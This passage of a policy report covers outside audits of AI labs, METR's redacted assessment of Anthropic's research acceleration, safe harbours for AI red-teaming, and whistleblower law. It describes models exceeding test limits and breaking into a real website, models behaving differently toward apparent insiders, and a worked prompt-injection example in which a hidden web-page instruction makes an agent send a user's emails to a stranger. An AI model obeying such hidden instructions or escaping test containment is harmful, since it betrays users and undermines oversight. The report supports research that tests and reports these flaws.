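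In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that nobody could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

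Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but found that the programme didn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which is separate from that pledge. Mowshowitz also thought that Goodfire's part looked like contract work, and passed on a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's researchers may well find and fix real problems, but an assessor that works mainly for a company's own researchers gives the public little assurance.

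Charnock and colleagues recommend a stronger default, in which evaluators get whatever they ask for unless the company gives them a specific reason for refusing. Under OpenAI's terms with Transluce, the company decides whether to grant the assessor's requests. The difference matters most when an auditor finds something unexpected and wants to follow it up.

More access also creates a risk that auditors who share an office with the staff will come to like them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Financial auditing deals with this risk partly by rotation. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company must hand it over after five years. AI companies could rotate evaluators much faster, but each new team would have to start again, and the investigators at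 OpenAI were still correcting basic misunderstandings on their third visit.

Models may also respond differently to insiders. Transluce found in August that leading models adapt to who the user appears to be, and that they tended to be more cautious with users who appeared to work for AI companies. The effect was small on average, but an embedded evaluator with an employee's account should still repeat some tests as an ordinary customer.

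### What auditors could leak, and what precautions cost

Companies have good reason to worry about giving auditors remote access. It requires a login that works over the internet, and someone who steals it might reach the model weights or switch off safety controls. Charnock and colleagues cite this risk as a reason to bring auditors on site, where the company controls the machines and physical access to them.

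Outside testers can also lose control of the models they are testing. OpenAI (2026) described two such cases from July. Irregular, a security company, accidentally left a test connected to the internet, and an OpenAI model broke into a real website that shared its name with the test's fictional target. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had allowed internet access on purpose, found 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits, two of them involving an OpenAI model. It contained the activity about an hour after its monitoring detected it. These cases show that outside testers need good containment, but testing on a developer's own premises isn't necessarily safer, since the far larger attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own test.

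Auditors on site create a different risk, because a scanner at the door can't detect what they have learned. They may overhear a conversation about an unreleased model, or see how engineers solve a problem that a competitor has failed to solve. Their notes can also end up in court. Charnock and colleagues cite the case of Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

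Other fields have dealt with similar worries. European Central Bank inspectors get a lockable room at the bank and read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, experts read a company's source code on a secured computer and take no copies, and every inspection is logged. AI companies can borrow most of these precautions, but each one limits the audit in some way.

| Precaution | What it guards against | What it costs the audit |
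|---|---|---|
| A supervised room, away from unrelated work | Overheard secrets, photographs and copying | Staff speak less freely, and auditors notice less by chance |
| Company-managed computers | Files leaving on an auditor's own laptop | The company may see every search, and auditors may lose their own tools |
| Read-only access | Accidental damage or sabotage | Auditors can't test whether a safeguard works |
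| Screening of notes before they leave | Code, weights or personal data getting out | The company learns early what the auditors suspect |
| Company approval of each auditor | Spies and conflicts of interest | The company can turn away a critic |
| An approved list of staff contacts | Disclosure of matters outside the audit | A worried employee can't approach the auditors quietly |
| A ban on working for rivals for a period | Secrets moving to a competitor | Fewer specialists will take the job |

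Read-only access would limit an AI audit more than it limits a bank inspection, because bank inspectors mostly want to know what the records contain. METR's employee found the weaknesses at Anthropic by attacking the monitoring system, and someone who could only read its settings might never have found them. A company could allow such attacks on a copy of the system, but the auditor would then have to establish that the copy matches the original.

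Company-managed computers are easier to justify because they stop large files, such as a model's weights, from leaving. But managers could follow an investigation search by search and prepare their answers. The company could reduce this risk by giving the activity logs to a small security team that may open them only if it suspects a leak, with each opening recorded for the auditor to see. Auditors also need to bring some of their own tests, which Transluce's agreement with OpenAI allows for some of Transluce's tools.

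Supervised interviews seem to offer the worst trade-off between security and transparency. A chaperone can't undo a disclosure once an employee has made it, so the company still depends on the nondisclosure agreement. The employee also has to criticise a colleague's work in front of a witness. The open letter's signatories were right to ask for private conversations. Limiting auditors to an approved list of employees does similar harm, because the employees with the most to tell may not be on it.

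Limits on later employment have a precedent in banking, where some senior American examiners must wait a year after leaving before they can take paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest that an evaluator under strict terms could be a smaller risk to trade secrets than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a competitor directly. Such limits would be a real burden, though, since few organisations can do this work and their staff could earn much more at an AI company. A ban that covered only jobs at rivals would also miss auditors who hope to work for the company under review, and they are the most tempted to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves in both directions between auditing and industry.

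Customers' conversations need protection from everybody, including auditors, and the open letter makes an exception for these conversations. An auditor could still check whether a provider deletes what it says it deletes, without reading any real customer's text. The auditor could open ordinary customer accounts, send messages containing unique made-up phrases, delete the messages and wait for the promised period to pass. Back inside the company, the auditor could then search its storage and backups for those phrases. Finding any of them would show that the provider had kept something it promised to delete.

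## Who decides what auditors may publish

An auditor can usually publish only what its contract with the provider allows. If an auditor finds that a provider's safety filter misses one dangerous request in fifty, for example, whether the public learns of it depends largely on terms agreed before the audit began.

### From a finding to a public report

The contract may not allow the auditor to test the filter at all, for example if the audit covers only how the company monitors its own staff. If the auditor does test the filter, a confidentiality clause will cover anything that isn't already public, including the one-in-fifty figure. The company will also want to read a draft before publication. This is useful because its engineers may notice that the auditor tested a filter they had already replaced, but it also gives the press office time to prepare.

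A right to redact an audit report gives a company much less control than a right to approve it. A company that can only redact may remove a figure, but the auditor can still publish the rest and, if the contract permits, tell readers that something is missing. A company with a right of approval can block the whole report, and readers may never learn that an audit took place.

Payment and the hope of another invitation both give an auditor a reason to be lenient. A company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the auditor back without breaching any contract. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment described below, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all worked with METR and supplied it with access and tokens. It could not study their unreleased models without their agreement.

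### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

In September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources, two unnamed people familiar with the talks, said the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Proposals under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

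According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators publish until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the description of strict control didn't fit all of its work. Evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but new firms need its approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said that it normally removes confidential details and that evaluators can disclose any large cuts.

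Anthropic's reply partly confirms the story, because a right to approve a report is editorial control. Anthropic's stated reason would justify letting it correct a new firm's mistakes, but that doesn't require a veto. OpenAI's offer is better, but "large" is the wrong test, because in the filter example the company would need to cut only one number.

Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, which states that the laboratories already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If that is accurate, some developers can accept much looser terms. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic is paying Faculty, but said when it announced the arrangement that evaluators should not be funded this way.

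### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how such terms can affect a report. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps build the next one sooner, outsiders have less time to examine each one.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that METR still got more access than it expected. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask for or get a chance to try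 the models itself.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wasn't unanimous, and said it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the change. Its rough guess was that AI accounted for 80% of the current acceleration.

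METR had sole control over its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The cuts covered key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

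Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason has some force as a safety argument, because a company that wants the industry to slow down shouldn't help its rivals speed up, but a company with no interest in safety would also want to avoid helping them.

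Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR hadn't reached a conclusion on this, so Anthropic had nothing to redact. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed the change. Under stricter terms, readers might not have known about the planned check.

### How much of the conclusion readers can check

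The main evidence left in the public report is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR found that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

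A multiplier of 1.1 means the pace has barely changed, while 2.9 means it has nearly tripled. METR's choice of a figure near two therefore probably depended a good deal on the evidence that readers can't see.

Scores for unreleased models also matter a great deal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that a reader who looks only at public models could argue that there was a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The scores for unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, but outsiders can't run those models, so they have to accept the scores.

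The cause of the acceleration is even harder to check, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of it to AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The remaining evidence is weak. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the company's speed-up.

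*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights a third finding, that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

| METR's conclusion | What readers can see | What Anthropic cut | Can readers check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast | The AECI analysis and its alternatives | Much of the other evidence of acceleration | Partly |
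| AI is the main cause | Staff opinions and informal polls | METR's reasons | Hardly |
| No obvious bottleneck lies ahead | METR's statement | Details of the bottlenecks and forecasts | No |

The second row has practical consequences. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress becomes twice as fast as before, or the company expects it to, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. An outsider would need the evidence about causes to judge whether the company had applied its own rule on time.

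### Reading a redaction summary

METR put a "redaction summary" at the top of the assessment. Its agreement with Anthropic let it disclose whether the company had used its right to redact, and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Knowing whether findings depend on the missing material is more useful than knowing how much was removed, because a company could redact a single decisive number. METR also gave Anthropic's reason for the redactions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Without these disclosures, readers might have thought the AECI analysis was the whole case.

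Even with a redaction summary, readers must take a lot on trust. A "majority" of the best evidence could mean three items out of five or thirty out of fifty. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

Readers also can't tell whether the missing evidence strengthens or weakens METR's conclusion. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, since METR had seen everything when it reached its conclusion. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it. Another expert might have read the same material and settled on a figure of 1.5.

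The summary covers only evidence that METR saw and Anthropic then removed. It doesn't cover requests that Anthropic declined, or evidence that a company leaves out of its own report from the start. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report left out evidence in this second way. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence but contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. A redaction summary for that report could therefore have been blank and still accurate. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

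### Whether the company gets too much credit

Critics argue that a company gains a reputation for openness from an audit it can control. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), Gyges wrote that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in the same research centre as some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

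The November assessment gave critics more to object to. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz wished for fewer redactions but offered Anthropic "kudos" for allowing the investigation, and accepted the redactions if they were necessary to get the report.

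Evaluators can reply that access on these terms still produces findings, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports support that argument. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could compare what the public would read with what the company had written. METR said at the time that its methods would not have held up if a developer had tried to game the review.

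In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text. It assessed versions from 11 February and 3 March, published both reviews, and explained how they differed. This is useful because a company that corrects its report after criticism would otherwise seem to have been right from the beginning.

The next review was much harsher. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing response as a "no" in its summary. A reader with only that summary could hardly have noticed this. METR agreed with the conclusion, but because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It expected Anthropic to revise the report and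 recommended that people read its original review rather than the one updated to match the changes.

METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

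The public sentence was true, but readers would have thought the company was further from its threshold than it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the November assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

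The critics are right that METR can't act as a regulator, but its reviews of the February and August risk reports are hard to dismiss as publicity for Anthropic. Those reviews are also better evidence of METR's independence than its main finding in November, that Anthropic's research is going twice as fast. A company preparing to sell shares may not mind such a finding. The check that Anthropic dropped, on how much computing it gives to safety, could have embarrassed it more.

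Other researchers need to see an evaluator's evidence even if the evaluator is fully independent. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) argues that the science of how people could lose control of AI is too young for outsiders to rely on an evaluator's judgment without seeing the evidence behind it. An accountant can sign a short opinion because accounting has detailed rules, and readers know roughly what the signature means. AI evaluators have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. With the evidence, other researchers could find mistakes and work out what the standards should be.

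### Remedies for disputed cuts

The easiest remedy is to require companies to give a reason for each redaction. Anthropic gave one reason for all of its redactions. If it had labelled each one as helping competitors, helping attackers or exposing personal data, readers could have seen how many were related to security. The labels would reveal very little, although the redactions that METR found hard to describe might need vague ones. A company could still choose a false label, so the evaluator would need the right to disagree publicly.

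A company could also give an unredacted copy to public officials. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full assessment. The company declined on 4 December 2026, saying the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers if made public. Byrne replied the same day, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), that this was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December. Mowshowitz supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

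Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic's reason for the cuts applies to its competitors but not to a parliamentary committee, which doesn't build models. Officials also don't depend on Anthropic for future invitations, so they would find it easier to object if the company had cut something merely because it was embarrassing. The public would still have to trust someone else's account, but it would have two to compare.

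Each extra copy of the report adds a risk of theft. METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, others probed METR's infrastructure and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive in either case, but it considered both near-misses and increased its spending on security. A parliamentary committee might well be easier to attack. Its members could avoid most of the risk by reading the report at Anthropic's office and taking no copy away.

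A neutral arbiter could settle disputes over publication that are too technical for politicians. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property. The arbiter would read the disputed passages under a nondisclosure agreement and decide which ones the evaluator could publish, perhaps with the exact figures rounded. Only one or two more people would be in a position to leak the information, but anyone able to judge how much a figure would help a rival has quite possibly worked for a rival and may not be neutral.

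An arbiter who waits for complaints may receive few, because an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to accept a doubtful cut. The arbiter could also check a random sample of the undisputed cuts. If ten of 50 undisputed cuts were unjustified, a sample of ten would include at least one of them about 92% of the time.

Delayed publication requires no extra copies and nobody new to trust. The company would set a date for restoring each passage it cuts. Forecasts about a future model, for instance, lose much of their commercial value once that model is on sale. But evidence about risk also goes out of date. If Anthropic really has doubled its pace, a six-month delay now covers as much progress as a year did before, and the company may have trained another model by the time readers see why METR was worried about the last one. Delay is more useful for judging the evaluator, because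 readers could check whether its forecasts came true.

The remaining proposal is to have someone other than the AI company choose or pay the auditors. For example, AI companies might contribute to a common fund, and an independent body would assign evaluators to each company. Evaluators could then write harsh reports without risking future invitations. Companies would worry more about leaks if they couldn't choose their evaluators, so they would need a right to object to a named person, and the independent body would decide whether the objection was fair. The social ties that Gyges describes would remain, because few people can do this work and many of them know each other. Companies could also still redact reports just as heavily unless the fund's rules covered redaction separately.

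## Research and warnings without the provider's permission

Researchers and journalists who have no agreement with a provider can open an account and test the service as customers. Willison found GPT-5's hidden system prompt this way, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues caught resellers substituting cheaper models. Customers choose their own questions and publish without showing anyone a draft, but the provider can close their accounts and in some cases sue them. Employees see far more than customers, but may lose their jobs for talking about it.

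### What the terms of use forbid

Terms of use commonly ban jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports such bans at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Midjourney, among others. The companies want to deter people seeking harmful answers, but researchers measuring how often a model gives such answers have to send the same requests.

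Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during research in the public interest. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge whether those suspensions were fair. They do describe the case of an artist who found that Midjourney, an image generator, had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and opening a new account was difficult because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

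Midjourney's terms warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's copyright and it cost the company money, the company would try to recover the money from them. The warning is reasonable for someone who sells copied pictures, but it also applies to someone who generates a copy to show that the model will produce one.

Other restrictions serve different purposes. Oracle's database licences have long banned customers from publishing benchmark results without the company's consent, and a vendor can argue that a badly configured test misleads buyers. In 2025 OpenAI began asking some API customers for government identity documents, to reduce unsafe use of its models. Identity checks make it harder for both banned attackers and banned researchers to return, and the provider can also see who is testing.

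Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that uncertainty about the rules affected what they studied. Some chose milder subjects or shared their findings only with close contacts. People who had given up on such research weren't in the sample, so the true effect may be larger.

### Hacking and copyright law

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who enters its computers without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. It is unclear whether a jailbreak does this, since the customer only sends text to the model, which they have permission to do. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, when it held that a person doesn't exceed authorised access by misusing information they are entitled to see.

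Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets companies sue people who get around technical locks on copyrighted material. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias in AI models. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, saying that their difficulties came from the platforms' control over access and not from section 1201. If that is right, changing copyright law would do little to help a researcher whose account the provider has closed.

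Journalists face similar accusations. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case and alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. A graduate student without a newspaper's lawyers to fight such a claim might drop the project.

The Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and the policy covers only the search for security flaws, so it leaves out much of what AI researchers study.

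### Two promises to researchers

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows the company's published rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat the research as authorised under computer-misuse law and waive any terms of use that forbid it. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

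The technical safe harbour deals with account suspensions. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and it would offer an appeal and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. It would also promise not to restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, report flaws promptly and avoid harming users. If they came across someone else's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

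In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which let them withdraw protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed them. HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes (schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws), has a fairer rule in its standard safe harbour for security research. Under that rule, if the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice in the security field.

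A company can't guarantee that researchers won't be prosecuted. Generating certain images is a crime in some countries whatever the purpose, so Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to provide guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbours of their own.

A 2025 proposal went further and called for a shared system for reporting AI flaws. *Safe harbor and the future of AI flaw reporting*, Ellis's post for the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, describes standard protections for researchers, better infrastructure for receiving reports, and coordinated disclosure. The system is modeled on software security, where researchers and companies have had decades to settle such rules.

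### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, though its limits remained ambiguous. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems other than ordinary security holes: agents that take harmful actions, attacks that hijack a user's agent, and leaks of proprietary information, including information about the model's reasoning.

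That programme still excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI's example is a prompt that makes a model use rude language or repeat something anyone could find with a search engine, and it is sensible not to pay for reports of those. For some serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons, OpenAI runs private campaigns that researchers must apply to join. The programme's listed categories also don't include a chatbot that deceives its user, but OpenAI may reward such a report case by case if the flaw leads directly to harm and the researcher can suggest a specific remedy.

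In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a safe harbour for good-faith AI research, which companies can use as a shared standard. According to CyberScoop, it is meant to protect people who study AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as security. By contrast, the policy IBM (2025) published a year earlier defines good-faith research as testing or investigating a security flaw.

Lawmakers have moved more slowly. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research. A later bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set up a voluntary reporting programme and support a national database of AI flaws (House Science Committee, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*). The bill's definition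 of a flaw includes accidents, failures and misuse, even if nobody acted maliciously (Quiver Quantitative, *H.R. 9333*).

| Programme or proposal | Does it cover security holes? | Does it cover harmful or deceptive behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| IBM safe harbour | Yes | No |
| HackerOne's standard safe harbour | Yes | No |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Yes | Yes, at companies that adopt it |
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Yes | No, OpenAI sends these reports to the safety programme |
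| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | No, OpenAI sends these reports to the security programme | Harmful acts by agents; other behaviour case by case |
| OpenAI private campaigns | Not their purpose | Selected dangers, for accepted applicants |
| H.R. 9333 database (proposed) | Yes | Yes |

### A flaw report from start to finish

Suppose a researcher hides an instruction in a web page. When a provider's agent summarises the page, it follows the instruction and sends the user's emails to a stranger. The researcher tests this with their own account, which contains only invented emails, so no real data leaks.

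OpenAI's safety programme accepts reports of a hijacking attack only if the attack works at least half the time. Twelve successes in 20 attempts are weak evidence of that, because an attack that works exactly half the time would do at least as well in about 25% of such tests. Sixty successes in 100 attempts are much better evidence, because the same attack would do at least that well only about 3% of the time. But 100 attempts to hijack an agent look like an attack, and the provider may suspend the researcher's account before the test is finished.

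The researcher then sends the provider a private report with the web page, the model's name, the dates and the results. A stolen email is easy to classify, but a report that a chatbot flatters lonely users into spending more time with it could stall at this stage, because the security team would see no break-in and the researcher may have no specific remedy to suggest. Longpre and colleagues found that even the likelihood of a reply varied widely between companies.

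The report should also set a deadline for publishing the details, usually 90 days. If the researcher sends the report on 1 March, the details stay private until 30 May. This gives the provider time to fix the problem without letting it wait indefinitely, as PHP's maintainers did with the flaw they first noticed in 2024.

The provider might block the hidden instruction the same night, but a reworded one may still work, so the researcher should repeat the test with several new wordings. If the provider has replaced the model in the meantime, a lower success rate doesn't show whether its engineers understood the flaw or got lucky.

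On 30 May the researcher publishes which versions had the flaw, how often the attack worked and what the provider changed. If variants of the attack still work, the researcher can leave out its exact wording.

Other providers' agents may obey the same hidden instruction, and warning those providers is probably the hardest step. To find out whether a second company has the flaw, the researcher has to attack its agent too, perhaps without a safe harbour. A confidentiality promise to the first company may prevent the researcher from sharing the details with the second. Software makers have coordinating bodies that can notify many companies at once, but an AI researcher may have to find the right contact at each one. A voluntary database would help only if providers read it and researchers could enter flaws privately before a fix existed. Each additional recipient could also leak the details,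 as happened with PHP.

### Whether permission would shelter attackers

Providers can object that attackers would pose as researchers to get a safe harbour's protection. Someone caught copying a model's hidden reasoning could claim to be studying leaks of it, and OpenAI's bounty invites people to report such leaks. The provider's staff would then have to investigate the claim while the copying continued.

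Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what the person did, so someone who kept the stolen material or never reported the flaw would not be protected. They also argue that bans mostly discourage people who obey rules, while attackers carry on. Both points are sound, but judging conduct afterwards doesn't undo any harm it caused.

Registration would help separate the two groups earlier. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and nonprofits approve researchers, issue them traceable API keys and take responsibility for misuse. A rate limit could then reduce the damage from a bad approval. With a limit of 5,000 requests a month, a researcher could run many of the audits described earlier. Copying on the scale that Anthropic reported in February 2026, more than 16 million exchanges, would take more than 3,200 registered researchers a full month. The accounts in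 that case averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a rate limit without registration would have achieved little.

These measures work less well if a single answer is dangerous. One good set of instructions for making a pathogen could be enough to cause harm, even if the person sends very few requests. For such subjects, OpenAI's private campaigns make sense, although the company chooses who takes part and could turn away its critics. An independent body could choose the participants instead.

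Registration also reveals the auditor, which would ruin a test for model substitution. A researcher could instead file a dated plan with a university and then test from an ordinary account. The provider would learn of the plan only if it suspended the account and the researcher appealed. This would protect the test, but the researcher might lose access for a while.

Staged disclosure limits what attackers learn from published research. Researchers give the affected providers the full attack first, publish a description after the deadline, and release the full attack once it is no longer useful to attackers. The delay should have an end date, or a provider could keep the evidence private by never fixing the flaw.

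### Employees who speak to journalists

Customers can't test an unreleased model, so the public may first hear of a danger from the company's staff. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported warnings from more than two dozen sources that AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) quotes one researcher's fear that much smarter models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". An Anthropic spokesperson said that withholding a model from the public while continuing to develop it "doesn't make it safe".

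So many sources are unlikely to share one personal grievance, but readers can't examine anonymous statements as they could a published test. The sources also took a risk. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his equity at stake. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because they mostly protect reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks didn't involve breaking the law.

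In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and gave another reason, which she disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may keep quiet for fear of the same treatment.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53 protects some warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken. According to the text published by FindLaw, the law forbids developers of the most powerful models to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports such a danger, or to ban such reports by contract. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates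 to whoever made the report, and show the reports to directors and officers every quarter.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds serious gaps in the protections. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which could mean a large part of the staff or only a small safety team. Contractors and outside evaluators get no protection, and an analysis for the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill. A company might also be able to identify an anonymous reporter if only a few people can use the reporting channel.

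The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover more people and also less serious dangers. In June 2026 two of its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
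|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Covered employees | Current and former employees and contractors |
| How serious it must be | A risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind | A "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security that the company fails to address properly |
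| Who can receive the report | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues with power to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues with power to act |
| What happens after retaliation | Damages, court orders, a fine of up to $10,000 | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

The federal standard seems better suited to AI, because an engineer who finds a fault can rarely calculate whether it might kill more than 50 people. SB 53's fine is trivial for a large developer, which by definition has revenue above $500 million, so a lawsuit by the employee is the greater deterrent. Neither measure expressly protects someone who goes to a journalist.

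### Reporting a danger without the trade secret

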